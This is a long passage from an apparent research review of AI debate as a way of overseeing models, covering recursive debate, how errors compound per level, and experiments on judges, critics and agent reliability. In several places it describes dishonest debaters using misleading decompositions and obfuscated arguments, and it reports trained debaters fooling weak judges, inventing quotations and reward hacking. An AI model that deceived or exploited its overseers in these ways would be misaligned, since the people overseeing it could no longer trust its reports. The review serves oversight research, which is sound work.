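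Cross-examination can't expose a mistake that every copy of a debater makes. If Alice has misunderstood how a library function works, her copies will all describe the same wrong behaviour, so their agreement shows only that she is consistent. Cross-examination also doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, because Alice can answer consistently without knowing where the flaw is.

It may also make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with each other but the opponent can't predict their answers. These aims conflict when the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't agree on one privately. They think the formal game has no equilibrium, so it isn't clear what training would converge to.

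### When the mistake is at the top

Suppose someone asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 80, and Alice reads this as a question about adults in general. She cites 99 trials, 80 of which found that the drug works. She describes every trial correctly and her copies confirm every detail, but few of the trials included anyone over 80, so she has argued well for an answer to a different question.

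More trials wouldn't help when Alice misreads the question. If she misreads 2% of questions, at least about 2% of her arguments address the wrong question, even if the evidence below is perfect. A misreading further down the tree does much less damage. If she misreads the description of one trial, she loses one vote out of 99.

Dishonest debaters can exploit this. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true, so an honest opponent who searches for a false subclaim won't find one.

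Li and colleagues' protocol can deal with a misreading if Alice has to list her interpretation as a subclaim. The interpretation then has the same role as the key study in the earlier example, and Bob checks it in 28% of debates. If she doesn't list it, the misreading is caught only if people notice that the trials don't answer the question. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this, and their guarantee doesn't cover a faulty split that people miss. The theorems for prover-estimator debate rest on a similar assumption. According to AISI, they assume that everyone, including Bob, knows which parts of a computation are fragile, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

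Asking several copies of Alice to restate the question before the debate would catch some misreadings. If 2% of her restatements were wrong at random, the majority of five would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. But if all her copies misread the same 1% of questions, the majority would still be wrong about 1% of the time. Showing the restatement to the person who asked would work better for those questions, because that person knows what they meant.

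Another remedy from Barnes and colleagues was to let both debaters present a positive case, so that an honest Bob could offer his own way of breaking down the problem instead of only attacking Alice's. Prover-estimator debate drops this feature, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the two debaters unequal roles in experiments too. AISI lists as an open problem whether a protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without also bringing back obfuscated arguments.

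## What do experiments show as debates get longer or deeper?

If every level adds a chance of error, deeper debates should reach the right verdict less often. Few experiments test this, partly because a debate can get longer in several ways. The debaters may talk for more rounds, show the judge more evidence, or split the claim again and continue on a smaller one. Only splitting the claim adds a level. In a debate with more rounds, the judge usually reads the whole exchange, so the debaters can still repair a bad argument later. In a recursive debate, if the debaters continue on a smaller claim that doesn't contain the flaw, the judge no longer sees it.

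### Pixels and passages

In the 2018 image game run by Irving and colleagues, each turn revealed one pixel, so a longer debate also gave the judge more evidence. When the liar had to name the false digit in advance, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% in the four-pixel game and from 59.4% to 88.9% in the six-pixel game. By these figures, debate removed a little over 70% of the judge's errors in both versions. The judge therefore probably did better in the longer game because more pixels were visible, not because the debaters had more chances to answer each other.

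Making the liar commit to one lie helped the honest side more than adding two pixels did. When the liar could change the lie during the game, the honest side won only 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six. Neither version of the game can show how debaters' mistakes build up, because the players were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge.

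Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can tell the judge anything, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. As in a recursive debate, the dispute narrows, from the animal to its eye and then to the colour of a single point. In informal games, players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie. Irving and colleagues left the formal experiment for later.

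Later experiments often used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed human judges arguments that people had written for right and wrong answers. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results in 2024 with debaters who could read the passage and judges who could not. Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, had mixed results when debaters and judges had the same information.

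Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helps less on QuALITY when the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain may therefore come from debaters finding the right quotation for the judge rather than from the depth of the debate.

Researchers sometimes chose not to structure debates as trees. In a progress update, Anthropic (2023) described debates that run as one linear transcript, with a judge who weighs the entire argument instead of a single crux. This was meant to make debates less brittle, but it made some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle.

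### Does another rebuttal help?

Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the full version, both debaters then add a rebuttal. The debate isn't fully adversarial, since the critic may agree and both sides can win.

Adding a critic to the proposer's defence raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. The score averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. For those three pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases.

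On the other two pairs, debate didn't help. The critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. In a reviewed sample of correct verdicts, one judge did its own checking 67% of the time when it saw only the solution, 16% when it also saw the critic's opening, and 31% after rebuttals. For the other judge, the figures were 61%, 25% and 53%. Rebuttals didn't improve these judges' accuracy, though they may have made the judges more careful.

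A turn that doesn't change a verdict could still help in training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style maths problems using one, two or three turns. Alice solves the problem, Bob criticises her solution, and in the three-turn version Alice replies. A weaker judge, kept fixed during training, decides whether her final answer is right. When Alice played alone, she learned to fool the judge, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob as critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak for much longer.

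Adding a third turn made no difference with the ordinary judge in preliminary runs. But when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, accuracy held up best with three turns and worst with one. The weakened judge with three turns was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge with two.

But in those turns, Bob often made up quotations from Alice's solution when arguing before the weakened judge, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

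Such win rates don't separate the critic's errors from the judge's. In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify solutions accurately, but improved only slowly at persuading the judge. The judge's task was also harder than judging a leaf, because the verdict depended on whether Alice's final answer was right. Even if the judge accepted that one of her steps was wrong, it might still have to solve the problem itself to check the answer.

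Kenton and colleagues also played each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob to look for signs that training had settled. Alice stopped improving consistently after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%. This is a practical version of the test a safety case would need, but it is much too coarse to detect the tiny gains that matter in the theorem on approximate equilibria.

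In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training without changing any model. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weak model scored every combination, and the researchers checked whether the solutions that did best in debate were correct. Adding a rebuttal round made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles, but less accurate on mathematical proofs in Lean. The main experiment used only 28 questions, so the difference between subjects is tentative.

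The group calls debates with more rounds "deeper", but its debaters don't split claims into subclaims. It lists protocols that do this as future work. Its method would be expensive to extend. Each question took about 52,500 model calls, which cost about $500. Adding one more turn, with 20 replies to every rebuttal, would take over a million calls and cost about $10,000 at the same price per call.

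Extra rounds can also make a judge worse. In *MADRAG*, a system for marking essays, one model points out an essay's strengths, another its weaknesses, and a third decides the mark. *MADRAG* (2026) reports that a second round sharply reduced agreement between the system's marks and the reference marks, perhaps because longer debates are wordier, drift more and contain more contradictions.

Most of these experiments used models as judges, and people may respond differently to the same arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the claim in its title on five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with models, covering ten scientific and technological discoveries. So if a model's judgment doesn't change after a good rebuttal, that is weak evidence that a person's wouldn't.

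### When the agents are trying to agree

Many more studies vary the number of rounds in cooperative multi-agent debate, where several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. No model has to defend a false answer, so these studies provide little evidence about how likely a dishonest debater is to win, but they do show what models do when they can revise their answers repeatedly.

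The first exchange often brings most of the benefit. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), agents turn descriptions of planning problems into mathematical models, and one round of debate raised accuracy on one benchmark from 54.1% to 79.3%. Further rounds kept helping on a complex benchmark but could do harm on simpler ones. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents debated 50 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy and the share of questions on which all three agreed had nearly stopped rising by the fourth round. In *Reading the Room* (2026), gains flattened after three rounds.

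In other experiments, extra rounds lowered accuracy. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy on mathematics problems declined slightly after the first few rounds, while increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6%. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), a pair of models debated for one to five rounds and was most accurate after one, at 79.7%. One of the two models did worse in longer debates mainly because it got stuck in loops.

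Other experiments show clear improvements. In *Unleashing Diverse Thinking Modes in LLMs through Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76% to 90% and peaked at three rounds. In *WISE* (2025), the strongest team's accuracy on visual puzzles rose from about 55% in the first round to about 65% in the third.

The two-state model of a debate in which both sides make mistakes gives one explanation for the plateaus. Suppose that in every round the agents correct 30% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. A team that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 60%, 66% and 70% in the next three rounds, and levels off at 75%. A team that starts at 80% falls to the same level. A flat curve may therefore mean that the agents are still making new mistakes as fast as they correct old ones, or that they have stopped changing their answers.

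To tell these apart, researchers have to count corrections and new mistakes separately. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites one study that did something like this and found that debate improved about 0.5% of discussions and made about 0.8% worse. According to the review, many studies stop after three or four rounds, so there is little evidence about what happens later.

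### Critiques of critiques

Some experiments with people come closer to recursion. In 2020, the research organisation Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which participants assessed short arguments about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some arguments for false claims because these arguments contained implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments had only a few steps.

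Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, measured accuracy at each level of critique. They asked 32 people to answer exam questions, to compare two existing answers (a critique), to compare two of those critiques, and so on up to a third-order critique. At every level, participants also answered the original question. The researchers then repeated the exercise with answers and critiques written by AI models of two sizes. The table shows how often people gave the correct answer.

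| Task and source of the material | Own answer | Critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, written by people | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics, written by people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Harder mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Harder mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Harder English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

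Accuracy rose at every level when people wrote the material, but dropped slightly at the third level when a model wrote it. Each task appears to have had 64 questions, so the drops amount to one to three questions and could easily be due to chance.

Part of the improvement came from having more attempts. In the first mathematics task, a majority vote among seven separate answers was right 85.9% of the time. But third-order critiques, which take about as much effort, were right 93.8% of the time.

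These results don't contradict the predicted decay, because nobody in the experiment was trying to mislead anyone and each critic saw everything from the levels below. A person who noticed that two earlier critics had overlooked a mistake could give the right answer, which a judge who sees only one leaf can't do.

### Multiplying success rates across levels

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) contains a formula very similar to (1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>. The paper studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for a stronger one still. The formula multiplies the success rates of the steps because the paper assumes that every step has to succeed.

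In one study, models of different strengths played four games and received ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the debate game, a model judge reads an exchange between two debaters. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at beating them. When the system being overseen has a 400-point lead in general ability, the calculated chance that the whole chain of oversight succeeds is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting hidden back doors in code, and 9.4% for a war game about an AI system trying to escape.

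Adding levels of oversight makes each step easier, but it also adds steps that can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the overseer is 500 points weaker in general ability than the system it oversees, but the game gives it a 200-point advantage over an equally able opponent. The paper's formula gives a single step a 15% chance of success. If the gap is divided into two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 55% of the time, and all three succeed 16% of the time. With ten, each succeeds 70% of the time, but all ten succeed only 3% of the time.

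Splitting each claim into more subclaims in a recursive debate involves the same tradeoff, but the levels in this study are generations of models, not subclaims. Engels and colleagues measured success in single games and used those results to calculate success across multiple levels, so their figures don't test whether failures at different levels are independent.

### Training a recursive debate

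Guan and Hou trained models on a protocol that splits claims into a tree. Their prover and estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The original claim is that a particular answer to a QuALITY question is correct. A much stronger commercial model replaces the human judge at the bottom of the tree and decides by majority vote over several checks.

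In an important departure from the theory, the estimator learned from the judge model's verdicts to give accurate probabilities, instead of playing to reduce the prover's reward. Its penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so always answering 50% would give a penalty of 0.25. The prover learned by reinforcement, with a separate penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

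Neither side clearly improved in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's penalty fluctuated with no steady trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the untrained model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters didn't do noticeably better. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model shows a more basic problem. The first subclaim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the leaf had no direct connection to the first subclaim, so even a perfect verdict on the leaf would reveal nothing about the original claim. The estimator also gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had been given the passage.

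Guan and Hou write in their abstract that agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Their results fit the second description much better, because a prover that barely changes hasn't learned to exploit anything. Their claim that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale seems too strong, since experiments with a model that can't write a relevant subclaim don't really test whether the protocol rewards honest ones.

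The experiment also can't show how errors grow with depth. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computation and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They describe a comparison with ordinary recursive debate but report no results for it.

### Has anyone measured the error per level?

A limited search of work published up to December 2026 found no study that estimated the error per level in a recursive debate and compared it with the predicted decay. Elasky and colleagues' models correctly judged 76–91% of complete solutions, which can serve as a rough substitute for accuracy at the top of the tree. A critic who chose subclaims with that accuracy would choose correctly at ten levels in a row only 6–39% of the time. But judging a solution differs from choosing between two halves of an argument, and the choice may get easier as the subclaims get smaller.

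The halved computation would suit a first experiment because an ordinary computer can supply the correct answer to every subclaim. Suppose a program runs for 4,096 steps. Alice and Bob are copies of a language model that can't run code, and Alice has to defend a false result. Researchers could change the depth of the tree without changing the problem by splitting each claim into more or fewer subclaims. Splitting into two gives 12 levels, splitting into four gives six, and splitting into 16 gives three. At every level, they would record whether the disputed claim was false, which subclaim Bob chose and whether Alice had made an unnecessary mistake. People would judge the leaves, so the experiment would also measure judge error.

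Researchers have to measure Bob's error rate in a separate test. Suppose they instead use the same debates, calculate how often Bob chooses correctly at each level when he has made no earlier mistakes, and multiply these rates. The product always equals the share of debates that end at a false leaf, whether or not his errors are independent, so it can't test the prediction.

Instead, they could test Bob on single choices that start from false claims at each level, and use the results to predict how well he will do in full debates. If he does much better than predicted, his errors probably cluster on certain questions. If he does worse, something about the debate itself must be making his later choices harder, such as the growing transcript or Alice's responses to his earlier moves.

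The experiment would be practical, since the debaters would write about 68,000 messages in total, not many more than Arcadia Alignment needed for one question. Testing 2,500 single choices at each of the 12 levels would measure an error rate of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points. If errors were independent, Bob should then stay on course in 89% of full debates. About 320 full debates would detect a five-point difference from that prediction 80% of the time.

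A second stage could have Alice write ten versions of each split and use the one most likely to mislead Bob. This would show how much error rates on ordinary splits underestimate those in a real contest. Arguments in everyday language would be harder to study, because experts would first have to establish which subclaims were true. Guan and Hou's results suggest also checking, before any training starts, whether the model's subclaims are relevant to the claim above them.

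## How often do language models err at each step of long work?

Nobody has measured ε in a recursive debate, so the nearest evidence comes from other long tasks in which a language model must get many steps right. Studies of such tasks imply average error rates between about one step in twenty and one in ten thousand. They also show that the errors are often far from independent.

### A half-life for AI agents

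METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked why a 16-hour task should be harder than an eight-hour one, if it is just one eight-hour task after another. He suggested a constant hazard, meaning that each minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If *T* is the agent's horizon, it completes a task of length *t* with probability

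2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

This is (1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup> with minutes in place of levels. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR has since revised these to about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36, which is slightly above the prediction. The model fits human results less well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts that they would complete 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

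In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis with the more flexible formula 2<sup>−(*t*/*T*)<sup>κ</sup></sup>. When κ is below 1, the risk per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. κ was estimated at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a κ of 0.6 lowers the predicted success rate on one-minute tasks from the 99% predicted by a constant hazard to 94%, but raises it on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to 9%.

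### What does a 50% horizon tell us about one step?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that METR's horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human working times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the start of 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

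To turn a horizon into an error rate, we have to decide how long a step is. With a constant hazard, a 27-hour horizon means an error rate of 0.04% if a step takes a person one minute, and 0.6% if it takes 15 minutes. Steps of equal length may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so progress from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

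The horizon also doesn't count mistakes that the agent fixes before it finishes, and it averages over very different tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, but solved only four of them reliably.

A 20-level debate that should succeed 90% of the time needs a critic who is right 99.5% of the time at each level. An agent's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is a poor guide to reliability that high. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon were equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, it would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 23 minutes. If its failure rate instead fell over the course of a task, as in a Weibull model with κ = 0.6, the limit would be 84 seconds. METR's own curve gives a third answer, and Ord concluded that we can't tell from the data which is right.

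### Do agents become more reliable as they go?

A κ below 1 doesn't show that an agent makes fewer mistakes later in a task. Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of failure per hour on half of its tasks and a 90% risk on the other half. In the first hour, it fails at 50% of the tasks. Nine tenths of the remaining tasks are easy, so in the second hour it fails at only 18% of the tasks that remained, although its hourly risk on each task hasn't changed.

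In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that any curve of the form 2<sup>−(*t*/*T*)<sup>κ</sup></sup> with κ below 1 can arise in this way, even when the risk rises within every task. Running each task twice helps to separate these explanations. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, the single task with the same success rate is shorter than two hours, and if the risk falls, it is longer. In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this length was clearly more than two hours. For the median leading model in the newer data, it was about 1.4 hours, which points to a rising risk. But when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

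This method assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. To test this kind of assumption, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The average error rate per step over those 24 steps rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. In a follow-up, most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (word fragments). When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and gave the model the second half as a new task, the error rate fell to that of a short chain. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had an even larger gap between chains of 48 and 96 steps.

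A debater's error rate may therefore depend on how much text it reads as well as on the claim in dispute. If so, debaters that read only the current claim and a few agreed facts should make fewer mistakes than debaters that read the whole transcript.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that needs no planning. Each model had a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without step-by-step reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, kept a correct total for 15 turns less than half the time. If its error rate was constant, it was at least 4.5% per turn.

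To find out why the error rate rose, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. With a flawless history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce plausible continuations of text also continues a pattern of errors.

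Earlier mistakes made even larger models less accurate, but they didn't affect models trained to reason before answering. Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and they never referred to those answers in their reasoning. Deleting the history helped the other models, but asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

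With reasoning, models could also handle many words in a single turn. The table converts these and other results into the constant error rates that would produce the same success.

| Model and task | Measured success | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, running total | 80% over 2,176 steps | 0.01% per step |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, running total | 80% over 432 steps | 0.05% per step |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, running total | 80% over 120 steps | 0.2% per step |
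| Qwen3-8B, chain of 24 steps | 87% over 24 steps | 0.6% per step |
| Qwen3-8B, chain of 48 steps | 72% over the first 24 steps | 1.4% per step |
| Best public models of November 2026, METR tasks | 50% over 27 hours | 0.04% per minute |

If these were critic error rates, the choice among them would matter little in a shallow debate. Over 20 levels, Bob would stay on course 76% of the time at the highest rate and 99.8% of the time at the lowest. Over 1,000 levels, he would almost never stay on course at the highest rate, but would do so 90% of the time at the lowest.

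### A million moves without a mistake

To check Alice's first report in the halved computation, Bob may have to work through 524,288 steps himself. Even if he erred on only 0.01% of steps, he would almost certainly make at least one mistake.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* shows how he might. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks to another peg one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, almost exactly the length of the halved computation. Leading models had failed with more than five or six disks.

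MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for each move and gives it only the information it needs for that move. It repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also throws out badly formatted answers, since a model that gets the format wrong has often become confused about the move too. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right move wins with probability

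1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

For *p* = 99%, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of four would give 99%. A lead of four would take about four calls per move instead of one. With the same method, Bob could reach the midpoint of the halved computation in about two million calls.

Voting works only because the steps are small. With a 1% error rate per step, a set of complete 1,000-step answers would rarely include a correct one to vote for. This may be why Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority votes on their running totals.

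The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. The plan is known in advance and each position has one best move, so a computer can count votes by matching identical answers. Choosing a move requires only the current position, not the earlier moves. But voting needs the right move to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, which isn't guaranteed even in this puzzle. In a Towers of Hanoi pilot that Zhao ran and set aside, failures concentrated on one systematic error.

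### Three departures from independent errors

Mistakes may be repaired, they may cause further mistakes, or they may come mainly from a few hard steps. The simple models below show how each possibility affects an agent's chance of success on a task with an initial or average error rate of 1% per step. The agent succeeds if its work is correct at the end.

| Pattern of errors | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
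|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| Repaired with a 10% chance at each later step | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| Same repairs, but the error rate rises to 5% after the first mistake | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| One step in 50 fails 40% of the time, the others 0.2% | 96% | 30% | 9% |

Repairs make the success rate level off, as in the two-state model of a debate, but they have to fix real errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that prompting a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers. If each step also had a 0.5% chance of spoiling correct work, the success rate would level off at 87% instead of 91%.

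Mistakes that cause further mistakes bend the curve down again only if the agent can recover from the first one, because mistakes after a fatal one make no difference. An honest Bob who takes a wrong turn under the ordinary rules has usually lost already, so self-conditioning would hardly change his chances. It could matter more under rules that let him go back up the tree, since his transcript would then contain the wrong turns he has admitted. Starting each level with a fresh copy of Bob would probably avoid this.

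Hard steps make the success rate fall in sudden drops instead of along a smooth curve. The last row assumes that the first hard step comes after step 20, so short tasks look safer than the average error rate suggests and long ones turn out worse. If researchers measured Bob's error rate only in shallow debates without a hard split, they would expect him to win 82% of 100-level debates instead of 30%.

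### Why these rates don't measure the critic

In all these tasks, the model carries out steps, which is closer to Alice's work than to Bob's. The error rates for arithmetic might be a rough guide to δ, the chance that Alice answers a small, mechanical subclaim wrongly. Bob compares claims that someone else wrote and decides which is false. Near the top of the tree, each claim may represent days of work, whereas the steps in Zhao's chains are all about the same size. An agent writing software can also run its code and see an error message, but Bob gets no such signal after choosing a branch.

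METR's November tests included a task somewhat closer to Bob's, scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people on this task, even though they were improving rapidly on tasks with checkable answers.

The puzzle and the arithmetic also involve no opponent. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses systems that split and cross-check work as MAKER does, but leaves general debate out of its main model because debaters' messages are persuasive and sometimes confidently wrong. An opponent could make errors much more common. Suppose 2% of possible splits make Bob choose wrongly half the time, and he never errs on the rest. If splits are drawn at random, his error rate is 1% and he wins 82% of 20-level debates. If Alice can instead draft ten splits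 at each level, and recognise and use any that would confuse him, his error rate rises to 9% and he wins only 15%.
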